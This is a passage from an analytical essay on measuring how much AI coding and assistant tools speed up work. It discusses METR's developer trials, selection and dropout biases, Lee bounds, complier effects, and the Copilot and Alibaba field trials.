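Some of the lost time may have gone into learning Cursor. Before the trial, 93% of the developers had used large language models, but only 44% had used Cursor. Burckhardt admits to having been "a bit overeager" to use AI on every task that allowed it, partly to learn Cursor. Learning it could be worthwhile even if the benefits came only after the study. The developers averaged eight or nine AI-allowed tasks of about two hours each, so each lost roughly three hours to the 19% slowdown. If what they learned later saved 5% of their working time, they would recover those three hours in 60 hours of work.

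Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over developers' first 50 hours of using Cursor, though developers should have become faster with practice if learning to use AI were the main cause of the slowdown. They also found a similar slowdown after leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks each developer did. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because leaving out eight per developer leaves only 29 of the 136 tasks.

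At first, the data included only one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and he was faster with AI. *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, identifies him as Quentin Anthony, a PhD student, and gives his speedup as 38%. Many people cited his case to argue that the others lacked practice. But after the paper came out, a second developer, who was slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including him changes the estimate for the most experienced group from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps, and developers who have used AI for longer may differ from the rest in other ways.

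### Ease, enjoyment and taking part in a study

People may also use AI because it makes work easier or more pleasant. In the exit interviews, one developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. Another participant wrote that repetitive tasks became more fun when the goal was to get the agent to do everything, but doubted that the work went faster. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that misjudging its effect on their speed was the only reason.

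Workers outside the trial can also be satisfied with AI that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) draws on survey responses from 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Of the engineers, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, although around 60% reported saving less than an hour. In the experiment on simple tasks by Yu and colleagues, participants using AI rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those working alone, so a person who chose AI to save effort would have been right even if it saved almost no time.

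Because METR paid developers by the hour, they also lost no money by choosing a slower, easier method. METR had considered bonuses for finished tasks, but worried that developers would split tasks up or lower their standards to earn more. It expected the hourly rate to have little effect on how people worked.

Still, these developers don't seem to have deliberately given up speed for comfort, since they thought they had saved 20% of their time. Ease may have contributed without their realizing it, if work that felt easier also felt faster.

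The developers may have used AI more because they knew they were in a study of it. METR's instructions left the choice to them, but its staff also trained them to use Cursor and sent some of them tips on using it better. In the Well-Typed account, one of the two participants remembered that both were "encouraged to use the AI as much as possible" on AI-allowed tasks, and typically began by giving the AI a link to the task and asking what to do. If others understood the rules this way, the trial came closer to testing forced use than METR intended.

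Becker and colleagues asked developers afterwards whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. Several said that the study had led them to overuse it. The paper is inconsistent about how much this mattered. Its summary of the factors describes a similar slowdown for overuse and normal use, but the caption to the detailed results describes a greater slowdown among those who experimented or used AI as much as possible. With 16 developers split into groups, either pattern could be noise. The study setting therefore plausibly explains some of the slowdown, but nobody can tell how much.

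### Chance

The interval from 2% to 39% barely excludes zero. Lijo reproduced the 19% estimate exactly from the public data, then recalculated the interval with a method designed for studies with few participants. The new interval includes zero, running from 0.2% less time to 42% more. If the true change was zero, the developers did no worse than they would have by declining AI, and only their beliefs about its effect need explaining.

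Task times are also very noisy. One participant spent over four hours on an AI-allowed task forecast at 30 minutes, and six minutes on an AI-disallowed bug forecast at 20. A few such cases on one side of the comparison could move the average, but METR estimates that 75% of the developers were slowed down, so the result did not come from one or two people. Other calculations give larger slowdowns. Lijo's comparison of total hours, adjusted for difficulty, shows that tasks took 24% more time with AI allowed, an uplift of 0.81x.

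A confidence interval accounts for chance in which tasks and people ended up in the data, but not for how much the effect would change with different projects, developers and working methods. A later reanalysis tried to include this variation by treating METR's trial as one of many that researchers could have run. In its model, a trial's result is the sum of the average effect across all such trials, a deviation particular to that trial, and sampling error.

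One trial isn't enough to estimate how large the deviations usually are, so the reanalysis used estimates from collections of randomized trials in medicine and economics. With one set of assumptions based on the economics trials, the average effect could be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. Even with the narrowest assumptions, based on medical trials, tasks in a new trial could take anywhere from half as long to 2.4 times as long with AI. Across five sets of assumptions, the probability that AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%.

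These ranges depend heavily on the borrowed figures, and nobody knows whether AI's effects vary between settings as much as those of drugs or economic policies. The reanalysis barely changes the estimate for METR's own trial, which stays at 18% to 19% more time, so it only slightly weakens the evidence that these 16 developers slowed down. However, the reanalysis greatly reduces confidence that another group with the same tools would have slowed down too, and shows that a later trial could find a speedup even if AI had not improved.

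### Employers who require AI

Even if no one misjudges the tools, an employer can make workers slower than they would be without AI by taking away the option to decline it. The loss depends on how much use the employer requires. In the example with four tasks, a worker with correct beliefs already uses AI on two, so a rule requiring AI on half of her tasks changes nothing. If the rule covers three tasks, she adds the 0.8x task and her realized uplift falls from 1.31x to 1.21x. If it covers all four, her uplift falls to 0.93x. The last task causes most of the loss because a worker who must use AI more often will start with the tasks where it does least harm.

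Requiring AI use can help a worker who underestimates AI. With a belief factor of 0.2, she never chooses to use it and stays at 1x. If she still ranks her tasks correctly, a rule requiring AI on two of her four tasks raises her to 1.31x. But a rule requiring it on all four would lower her to 0.93x.

METR's trial gives some indirect evidence on what requiring workers to use AI might do, since its developers prompted AI on most tasks where it was allowed and at least some felt encouraged to. But no employer checked their usage, and they could stop whenever they liked. A direct test would randomly assign some staff to required use and others to free choice, with the same tools and similar work.

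### Losing the ability to work without AI

Heavy use of AI can also make people worse at working without it, which lowers the baseline and so inflates the measured gain from AI, as with the worker in the previous section who lost half her skill. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes two recent studies of whether such losses happen. In a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin, people who had AI help with unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later skill assessment, and those who delegated everything learned least. Sankaranarayanan compared people who used AI without restrictions to people who used it with structured support. The groups were equally productive while building their software, but when they later had to maintain it without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the supported group.

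These results concern skills people were still learning. They don't show that experts lose abilities built over many years, or how quickly that would happen. Sankaranarayanan also compares two ways of using AI, so the gap reflects how people used it, not whether they used it.

Skill loss can't explain METR's slowdown, because developers who had become slower without AI would have made AI look more helpful. Becker and colleagues note that it could explain part of the apparent speedup among the most experienced Cursor users. Such speedups will become harder to interpret if developers spend years doing most of their work with AI.

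### Using AI too little

People can also underestimate AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, in which every participant had to build the same simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, an uplift of about 2.3x, but participants estimated a gain of only about 35%, or 1.35x, which gives a belief factor of roughly 0.6. In the four-task example, a worker who underestimated AI this much would use it only on the 4x task and reach 1.23x instead of 1.31x.

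This error can't take realized uplift below 1x, but it can waste most of the tools' potential gains. It may also last longer, because someone who has stopped using AI sees no new evidence about it. In research by The Pragmatic Engineer with about 200 software engineers, non-users very commonly said they had tried AI tools, found them disappointing and stopped.

Even an accurate belief about AI's usefulness becomes an underestimate if the tools improve and the worker doesn't notice. Suppose AI becomes twice as fast on each of the four tasks, so their potential uplifts are now 1x, 1.6x, 2.5x and 8x. A worker who keeps using it only on the two tasks where it used to help gets a realized uplift of 1.58x, although 1.86x is available. If she gave up on AI after trying the old version, she stays at 1x.

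## The developers and tasks missing from uplift experiments

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to test whether newer tools had changed the result of the first. It published the results in February 2026 but warned that they were an "unreliable signal" of AI's current effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The median developer had 10 years of experience. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, but cut pay from $150 an hour to $50.

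| Group | Change in time | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both intervals include no effect, but some readers still took the first row as a finding. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned about posts claiming that the study had shown an 18% productivity boost. The estimated uplift rose from 0.84x for the original 16 developers to 1.22x in under a year, but the second figure covers only the 10 who came back, and they may have submitted different kinds of tasks. METR believes that developers probably did gain more from AI by early 2026, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

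Becker and colleagues had suggested that small, new projects might see substantial speedups, yet the group that included such projects, in the second row, had the lower estimate. The intervals are wide enough that this could be chance, or the new recruits may have held back more of their best tasks.

### Developers who would not join

Participants had to agree to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. A larger share of developers than before told METR they didn't want to do this, but METR doesn't report how many refused. When asked to return, one participant from the first trial was "torn" because they wanted to help update the evidence but enjoyed using AI too much to give it up.

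The first trial showed a hint of this problem. Nobody raised it while Becker and colleagues were recruiting, but after the study one developer said they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to lose AI for half their work.

METR concludes that its trial is missing the developers with the most optimistic expectations of AI. If these developers also gain the most from AI, the trial underestimates the average uplift. The lower pay of $50 an hour makes the bias harder to judge, because it probably put off developers with well-paid work elsewhere, and nobody knows whether they gain more or less from AI than those who accepted.

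### Tasks that developers held back

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

Pay affects this decision too. If that developer submitted such a task and was randomly assigned to do it without AI, it would take 18 extra hours. METR would have paid $2,700 for those hours at the old rate, but only $900 at the new one. A developer who values an hour at $100 would gain from those extra hours in the first trial but lose in the second, so they might start withholding the task even if AI hadn't improved. METR thinks selection increased mainly because developers expected more from AI, and that the pay cut also contributed.

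On the podcast Latent Space, Joel Becker contrasted this with early 2025, when developers "basically were giving us all of their issues". But Ruby, one of those developers, who works on the code of the website LessWrong, recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* not wanting to risk having to work without AI on tasks that felt important or daunting. Ruby also left out large, open-ended projects, which were hard to package for the study, although AI might have sped them up more. The first trial may have missed some high-uplift tasks as well, but Becker's account suggests this was much less common.

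### Losing the top of the distribution

When developers can decline AI, every task with potential uplift below 1x counts as 1x, so the data don't show how low potential uplift goes. In the second trial, developers also avoided the condition without AI by leaving out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The data are therefore censored at the bottom and truncated at the top, and researchers can't count the missing tasks unless they ask the developers.

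Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. Seven have a potential uplift of 1.1x and three have a potential uplift of 5x. With AI, the seven take 6.36 hours in total and the three take 0.6, so the ten tasks take 6.96 hours, a true uplift of 1.44x. If she withholds the three high-uplift tasks from the study, the measured uplift is 1.1x. If she withholds only one of them, it is 1.33x.

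If the tools improve and two of the 1.1x tasks become 5x tasks, her true uplift rises to 1.80x. But if she withholds these two as well, the study still measures 1.1x, so developers can become much faster while repeated trials show no progress. METR expects this selection to get worse as capabilities and expectations grow.

The study can underestimate uplift by more when developers withhold long tasks. If the developer was right that the withheld task would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, its potential uplift was 10x. Combined with other work that takes 20 hours without AI and has an uplift of 1.1x, it would give a true uplift of 1.98x, but the study would again measure 1.1x.

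The size of the error also depends on how the speedups are averaged. For all ten tasks in the first example, METR's method of comparing logarithms would give 1.73x instead of 1.44x, because it gives more weight to the three large speedups. Without those three tasks, both methods give 1.1x.

### Tasks abandoned after the draw

Some developers submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them if random assignment ruled out AI. One finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. This differential dropout can bias the comparison because the two conditions no longer contain similar tasks. Withholding tasks shrinks both conditions alike, so the comparison is still fair for the tasks that remain.

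When a study compares average times, the direction of the bias depends on how long the abandoned tasks would have taken by hand. Suppose the developer with ten one-hour tasks submits all of them, but abandons the three 5x tasks whenever she can't use AI. The tasks she finishes by hand still average one hour, so with enough repetitions the study correctly measures 1.44x. Now suppose those three tasks take three hours each by hand. Her true uplift is 1.96x, but the study has no by-hand times for the three-hour tasks because she abandons them. It compares an average of one hour without AI to 0.82 hours with it, and measures 1.22x.

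Developers seem more likely to abandon long, tedious tasks than short ones, so dropout probably makes the measured uplift too low. Adjusting for developers' time forecasts from before the draw can reduce this bias, but it can't account for tasks they abandoned because the work was harder than they expected.

Dropout doesn't seem to have mattered much in the first trial. Developers failed to complete seven AI-disallowed tasks and six AI-allowed ones. Becker and colleagues found that AI made tasks take 21% longer among developers who completed all their tasks, close to the 19% for the whole group. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because they were too hard, and said the ban on AI wasn't the reason.

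### Hours spent on several tasks at once

By late 2025, many developers were using agents that could work unsupervised for some time. Developers often started another task while an agent worked on the first, and some told METR that they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Suppose a developer has two tasks that each take two hours by hand. She gives each to an agent, moves back and forth between them, and finishes both after an hour and a half. Her uplift is 4 ÷ 1.5, or 2.67x. If she logs the full hour and a half for each task, the study measures 1.33x. If she logs only the 15 minutes she spent writing prompts for each and forgets the time she spent checking the results, it measures 8x. Misreported hours can bias the estimate in either direction, and nobody knows which error was more common.

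The design causes a second problem, which more clearly lowers the estimate. Becker told Latent Space that developers are supposed to work only on the one task they have been randomly assigned, although many no longer work that way. If they follow this rule, the trial leaves out whatever they would normally gain by running several agents at once.

In its February account, METR judged the problems with abandoned tasks and logged hours to be less severe than the missing developers and withheld tasks. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, gives selection and multitasking as the two reasons this kind of trial is now unreliable.

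### Looking for the missing gains in the remaining data

Very large uplifts on the missing tasks would be more plausible if AI's effect varied a lot among the tasks that developers did submit. TFD (2026) looked for such variation using METR's public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a post on the blog The Floating Droid. The percentages in the post are reductions in time.

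| Estimate | Less time with AI allowed | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 6% | 1.06x |
| Tasks with a forecast saving below 60 minutes | 5% | 1.05x |
| Tasks with a forecast saving of at least 60 minutes | 12% | 1.14x |
| Developer with the largest estimated effect | 25% | 1.33x |
| Synthetic case with generous assumptions | 20% | 1.25x |

The second and third rows divide tasks by the saving developers forecast before the draw. AI helped more where they expected a large saving, but the difference is modest and may be partly an artifact of how TFD divided the tasks. TFD first used the raw difference between the two forecasts, got odd results, and switched to a threshold. After some experimenting, TFD chose a threshold that gave a large gap, to see how high the estimates could plausibly go. The post gives no margins of error, so the gap could also be noise.

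The 25% comes from a model that estimates an effect for each developer. These individual estimates are very uncertain because each developer completes only a small number of tasks. Ruby, for instance, learned from METR that the range for their own speedup in the first trial was -200% to 40%. The highest of many noisy estimates is also likely to be partly due to luck. TFD's model reduces this problem by pulling individual estimates towards the average, but doesn't remove it.

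For the synthetic case, TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favorable ones in the data. It estimated the effect on missing tasks by adding the 7-point gap between the two groups of tasks to the average effect. Averaging this estimate with the original effect gives about 10%. The same steps for the developer with the largest effect, starting from 25%, give 28.5%. The average of these two results is roughly 20%.

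TFD says that this method can't correct for selection, because there are no data on the missing observations, and that none of its figures is a best guess. Some of the assumptions favor a higher estimate. They treat half the work as missing, although METR thinks selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, and they give a lot of weight to a single developer. The result could still be too low, because the method extrapolates from effects in the remaining data. For the developer who withheld her three 5x tasks, every remaining task has an uplift of 1.1x. TFD's method would find no variation and estimate her overall uplift at 1.1x, when it is actually 1.44x.

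### What statistical bounds could recover

Another approach is to calculate the range of effects that the missing data allow, instead of a single estimate. Labor economists have long dealt with a similar problem. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) examined whether the Job Corps, an American training program evaluated in a randomized experiment, raised wages. But people without jobs have no wages to record, and the program itself affected who had a job.

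The most cautious method fills in every missing wage with the highest or lowest plausible value, whichever makes the bound more extreme. About four years after random assignment, this put the program's effect between -75% and +80%, a range too wide to be much use. Lee's alternative assumes monotonicity, meaning that the program may move some people into employment or keep some out of it, but not both. The difference in employment between the groups then gives the number of extra people in the data because of the program. Nobody knows who they are, but at the extremes they are the highest or the lowest earners, so removing each set in turn gives a lower and an upper bound. At the same four-year point, Lee could reject effects below -3.7% and above 11.2%.

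The same method would work for abandoned tasks. Suppose developers finish 95 of 100 AI-allowed tasks in an average of 1.8 hours, and 80 of 100 AI-disallowed tasks in an average of 2 hours. Comparing these averages gives an uplift of 1.11x. To compare equal numbers of tasks, researchers would remove 15 from the AI-allowed group. If the 15 longest average 5 hours, removing them cuts the group's average to 1.2 hours and gives an upper bound of 1.67x. If the 15 shortest average 0.2 hours, removing them raises the average to 2.1 hours and gives a lower bound of 0.95x.

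These bounds apply only to tasks that developers would finish with or without permission to use AI. They exclude tasks that developers would abandon without it, where AI may help most. Monotonicity, the assumption that permission affects completion in the same direction for every task, could also fail. Developers might abandon some tedious tasks when AI is banned, and abandon other tasks when it is allowed because an attempt with AI failed. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) relaxes the assumption by letting the direction depend on characteristics recorded beforehand, and shows that the original version fails in the Job Corps data. In an uplift trial, the direction could depend on developers' forecasts, with one direction for tasks where they expect a large saving and another for the rest.

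Lee's method can't correct for tasks that developers never submitted, because those tasks are missing equally from both conditions and leave no difference to trim. A trial could have no dropout and still miss every task with a large uplift.

It is still possible to work out how much the withheld tasks could matter. Let w be their share of the total hours by hand, U the uplift on submitted tasks and V the uplift on withheld ones. Then

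true uplift = 1 ÷ ((1 − w)/U + w/V)

The table applies this to the new recruits' 1.04x, treating it as a ratio of total hours and ignoring its margin of error.

| Share of hours withheld | If AI makes no difference to them | If AI gives 5x | If AI finishes them instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04x | 1.13x | 1.16x |
| 30% | 1.03x | 1.36x | 1.49x |
| 50% | 1.02x | 1.72x | 2.08x |

The last column is an upper limit, because even an infinitely fast tool can't save more hours than the withheld tasks would have taken. The share of hours withheld matters more than whether AI speeds those tasks up by five times or a hundred. METR's survey doesn't measure this share. It found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld something, which could be one task or most of their work. If all developers had the same amount of work and half of them withheld a fifth of their hours, only 10% of hours would be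 missing. A trial could narrow the range a lot by asking developers to list every task they withhold and estimate how long it would take without AI.

Developers who refuse to join the study create the same problem on a larger scale. In principle the formula covers them too, with w as their share of all the work the study is meant to represent, but that share is even harder to determine.

### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

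METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity, because the developers withheld the tasks on which they expected the largest gains. METR goes a little further in the *Progress Report* than in the February account. It says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", with a true effect likely larger than the raw results.

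"Lower bound" here describes the likely direction of the bias. Lower values are still possible, since both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, an uplift of 0.92x.

A skeptic can object that reluctance to work without AI shows only what developers believe, and in the first trial they believed they were faster when they were slower. A reader replying to Ruby's account of that trial similarly argued that one of the worst times to look for reasons to dismiss a study is when it shows your memory of a speedup to be wrong. Becker told Latent Space that very bullish estimates of speedup are still somewhat inflated, partly because people tend to expect too much.

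If the beliefs are wrong enough, the bias can change direction. Suppose the developer with ten tasks is mistaken about the three she withholds, and their potential uplift is 0.8x instead of 5x. She still uses AI on them in her ordinary work, so her true uplift over all ten tasks is 0.99x. The study still measures 1.1x, which is too high.

Developers in the second trial also seem to have been over-optimistic. On tasks where they forecast that AI would save at least an hour, TFD estimated that it reduced the time by 12%. A 12% reduction saves an hour only if the task would otherwise take more than eight hours. If TFD's rough estimate is about right, the developers overestimated the savings unless these tasks were that long on average.

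But METR's argument holds as long as AI helps more, on average, with the tasks developers withhold than with the ones they submit, even if the developers' beliefs are inaccurate. If a developer expects a 5x speedup on a task but would get 1.5x, withholding it still lowers an estimate of 1.1x. Some evidence suggests that developers can rank tasks by how much AI helps even when they overestimate the gains overall. In the first trial, the slowdown disappeared on the tasks with the largest forecast speedups, and TFD's split points in the same direction. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but the developers' expectations are a poor guide to the size of the error.

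The argument is weaker when developers avoid working without AI for reasons other than speed. One participant compared doing too much "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison could refer to a large loss of time or mostly to a loss of comfort. If a developer withholds a task because it would be unpleasant without AI, the uplift on that task could be higher or lower than on the tasks she submits.

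## Permission to use AI and actual use

Even a trial with no missing developers or tasks would measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs from the effect of using it. Developers do not use AI on some tasks where it is allowed, and those tasks dilute the average effect.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of giving people permission to use AI or access to it, whether or not they use it. The complier effect is the average effect of use in cases where people use AI if allowed and don't use it if disallowed. Economists also call the complier effect the local average treatment effect.

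### Working out the effect of use

Take a trial in which tasks average 100 minutes with AI disallowed and 88 minutes with AI allowed, so access cuts average time by 12%. Developers use AI on 60% of the allowed tasks and on none of the disallowed ones. Over 100 allowed tasks, access saves 1,200 minutes. If it changes nothing on the 40 tasks that developers do by hand, the other 60 must account for the whole saving, at 20 minutes each. The general formula is

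complier effect = effect of access ÷ (usage rate with access − usage rate without access)

which here gives 12% ÷ (60% − 0%) = 20%. If developers had broken the rules and used AI on 10% of the disallowed tasks, the gap in usage would be only 50 percentage points, and the complier effect would be 24%.

The 20% is a share of the average task's time. To find the uplift on the tasks where developers used AI, an analyst needs to know how long those tasks would have taken by hand. If all tasks would have taken equally long by hand, the uplift is 1.25x. But if the 40 tasks done by hand averaged 70 minutes, the other 60 would have averaged 120 minutes by hand and averaged 100 with AI, so the uplift is 1.2x. The realized uplift over all tasks is 1.14x in both cases.

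The adjustment also makes slowdowns larger. In METR's first trial, where developers prompted AI on about 84% of the recorded AI-allowed tasks, it would raise the estimated increase in completion time from 19% to roughly 23%. It also widens the margin of error by about the same factor, so it doesn't make a noisy result more conclusive.

### What the formula assumes

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that this formula gives the average effect among people whose participation depends on the assignment. One of their examples is a study that used randomly drawn Vietnam-era draft lottery numbers to estimate how military service affected earnings. The estimate applies to men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one, and does not measure the effect on men who would have volunteered regardless.

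Random assignment alone doesn't justify the formula. Most importantly, permission to use AI must not affect tasks done without it. This condition fails if developers spend time deciding whether to use AI, or learn a technique from it on one task and apply it by hand on the next. In the example, if permission adds three minutes of deciding to each of the 40 tasks done by hand, the true saving from AI on the other 60 is 22 minutes per task, not 20. If permission comes with training that saves six minutes on each task done by hand, the true saving from AI on the others is only 16 minutes per task.

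The definition of use matters for the same reason. A developer who spends 15 minutes on a failed attempt with AI and then writes the code herself has used AI, but an analyst who counts only tasks with AI-written code would miss that use.

The formula also relies on a version of the monotonicity assumption behind Lee's bounds, which here means that access never makes anyone less likely to use AI. Imbens and Angrist show that without this assumption, a trial could find no effect even if the treatment helps everyone, because people who switch into use can cancel out people who switch away from it. This could happen if control-group staff used AI on private accounts, while some staff with the official tool avoided AI because their employer could see what they typed. If nobody in the control group uses AI, monotonicity must hold, and the complier effect is the average effect on the tasks where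 people choose to use it.

### Why the complier effect isn't forced-use uplift

Like the censored data described earlier, the trial in the example doesn't show how AI would have affected the 40 tasks where developers declined it. Its result is therefore consistent with a wide range of possible effects from requiring developers to use AI.

Economists say people select on gains when those who expect to benefit more are more likely to take part. Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, model a person who takes part if the gain exceeds the cost, which can include effort or dislike. Roy's original model is the special case with no cost, in which people choose the better-paid occupation.

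They rank people by an unobserved reluctance, u, that runs from 0 for those most ready to take part to 1 for those least ready. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect at a given level of reluctance. Applied to tasks, it is

marginal effect at u = average of (time by hand − time with AI) over tasks with reluctance u

Developers in the example use AI on every task with u below 0.6. The complier effect averages the marginal effects over u from 0 to 0.6, while the effect of forced use averages them over u from 0 to 1.

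The table shows two patterns that fit the trial equally well, assuming every task takes 100 minutes by hand. In the middle column, developers decline exactly the tasks that AI would slow down. The saving falls in a straight line from 40 minutes at u = 0 to zero at u = 0.6 and a 27-minute loss at u = 1. In the last column, developers decline tasks for unrelated reasons, such as habit, and the saving is the same at every u.

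| Tasks | Minutes saved if developers select on gains | Minutes saved if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% where they use AI | 20 | 20 |
| The 40% where they decline it | −13 | 20 |
| All tasks, under forced use | 7 | 20 |

A manager needs to know which column is right before encouraging people to use AI more. If reminders raise usage from 60% to 80% of tasks, the average saving per task falls from 12 minutes to 10.7 in the middle column but rises to 16 in the last column. Researchers could distinguish between the two by randomizing the reminders as well as access.

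Heckman and Vytlacil cite studies of schooling, job training and migration in which effects usually varied with people's readiness to take part. They also stress that different ways of encouraging participation give different complier effects, because each persuades different people. A trial that encourages workers to use an AI tool by email could therefore produce a different estimate from one that relies on a manager's request, even if both trials are flawless.

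### The first large trials with software developers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot worked as autocomplete. The results now mainly describe early coding assistants, but they remain useful because they cover both take-up and the effect of access.

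The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposal to merge code into a larger project. The figures in brackets are standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
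| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Random assignment | Access for 50%, by person or team | Access for 61%, by person | Order in which teams got access |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training and managers | None |
| Take-up in the group with access | 44% by week 29 | 62% by the end | Not given for the trial period |
| Effect of access on pull requests | +3.9% (3.8) | +9.4% (9.7) | Not reported |
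| Effect adjusted for take-up | +27.4% (12.9) | +17.9% (18.7) | +54.0% (42.6) |

Averaging the adjusted effects, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives the paper's main estimate of 26% more pull requests among developers who adopted Copilot, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. The effect of access, pooled over Microsoft and Accenture, was 4.7%, with an interval from 2% fewer pull requests to 12% more. The 26% figure therefore overstates the gain from handing out licenses, at least during the trial.

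Low take-up explains much of the difference. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. The trial began before the release of ChatGPT, and many may have ignored the invitation email. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5% within two weeks. Dividing the 3.9% effect by the final take-up of 44% gives an effect of about 9%, but most adopters had Copilot for only the last part of the trial. For the same 29 weeks, Cui and colleagues estimate an adjusted effect of 22%, which implies that the gap in take-up averaged about 18 percentage points.

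The higher estimate in the table, 27%, comes from a method that gives more weight to weeks when take-up differed more between the two groups. The method also uses data from after the control group got access, since that group was slower to adopt. The weighting makes the estimate more precise, but if Copilot improved during the trial, it also changes which version of the tool the estimate applies to.

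Cui and colleagues count a developer as an adopter from first use onward, even if they later stop. The 26% estimate is therefore the effect of having tried Copilot, averaged over those who kept using it and those who stopped. It could understate the gain from regular use.

Accenture also ran an earlier trial but abandoned it after layoffs that included 42% of the participants. The trial's adjusted estimate was 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Microsoft hadn't recorded when the control group began using Copilot. Including this trial lowers the headline estimate from 26% to 21%.

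By the end of the data period, 82% of Microsoft developers with below-median tenure had adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-tenured developers. The newer group also seemed to gain more, with estimates of 27% to 39% across three measures of output, against 8% to 13% for the others. This pattern is consistent with selection on gains, although the differences in estimated gains could be due to chance. Adoption was less clearly related to earlier productivity. Developers who had completed fewer pull requests before the trial adopted sooner, but by the end a slightly larger share of those who had completed more had adopted.

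Cui and colleagues don't know whether adopters gained more than other developers would have. They suggest that Accenture's developers may have adopted partly to please their managers, while Microsoft's email left developers freer to decide based on the benefit they expected. That could explain the higher estimate at Microsoft, but many other things could too, given that there were only three companies and the margins of error were so wide.

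By January 2024, adoption had reached 76% among the Microsoft developers who got access first. If later adopters gained as much as early ones, giving everyone access would have raised output by about 20% by then. The increase would be smaller if the developers with the most to gain adopted first.

### Take-up in other workplaces

Microsoft later ran a trial of its 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, at large companies that could buy only a limited number of licenses. According to *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), each company assigned at least 50 of its licenses at random and did not require the recipients to use Copilot for particular tasks. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that 38% of the recipients used it in an average week. The effect of using Copilot in a given week would therefore be about 2.6 times the effect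 of having a license. The 44% at Microsoft counts everyone who had ever tried the tool, so it isn't comparable to this weekly figure.

A trial at the online retailer Alibaba recorded whether staff used AI in each customer service chat. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 chat staff with less than a year of experience. Over four weeks in early 2024, a random half of them received AI suggestions about what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. They used AI in 21.5% of chats. Of the staff offered suggestions, 17.9% never used AI and 6.2% used it in every chat.

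| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% less | 27.6% less |
| Length of the chat | 1.1% less | 4.1% less |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | 0.04 points higher | 0.18 points higher |

Ni and colleagues count AI as used only if the worker sent a suggestion, with or without edits. Someone who read the diagnosis and typed their own reply would count as not using AI, though the diagnosis may have helped them. To check whether access had effects without use, the study looked at staff who never sent a suggestion and found no significant change in the main outcomes. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't cover regular users who read a suggestion and wrote their own reply.

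The staff with the lowest earlier ratings used AI most, in 39% of chats, while the top fifth used it in 18%. This fits selection on gains, since access raised the ratings of the bottom fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. Access also made the top fifth's customers slightly more likely to return with the same problem, so the quality of these workers' service fell even though they could have declined every suggestion.

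They identified problems faster, and their chats took about as long as before. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool led them to spend more time in other simultaneous chats, leaving customers waiting. So free choice may have kept their speed from falling without protecting quality, and measuring only time would have missed the harm. The exact sizes of the effects may be unreliable, because those for the bottom and top groups are surprisingly large next to the average of 0.04 points. Sorting people by past ratings also puts some in the extreme groups by luck, and their ratings would drift back toward the average even without AI.

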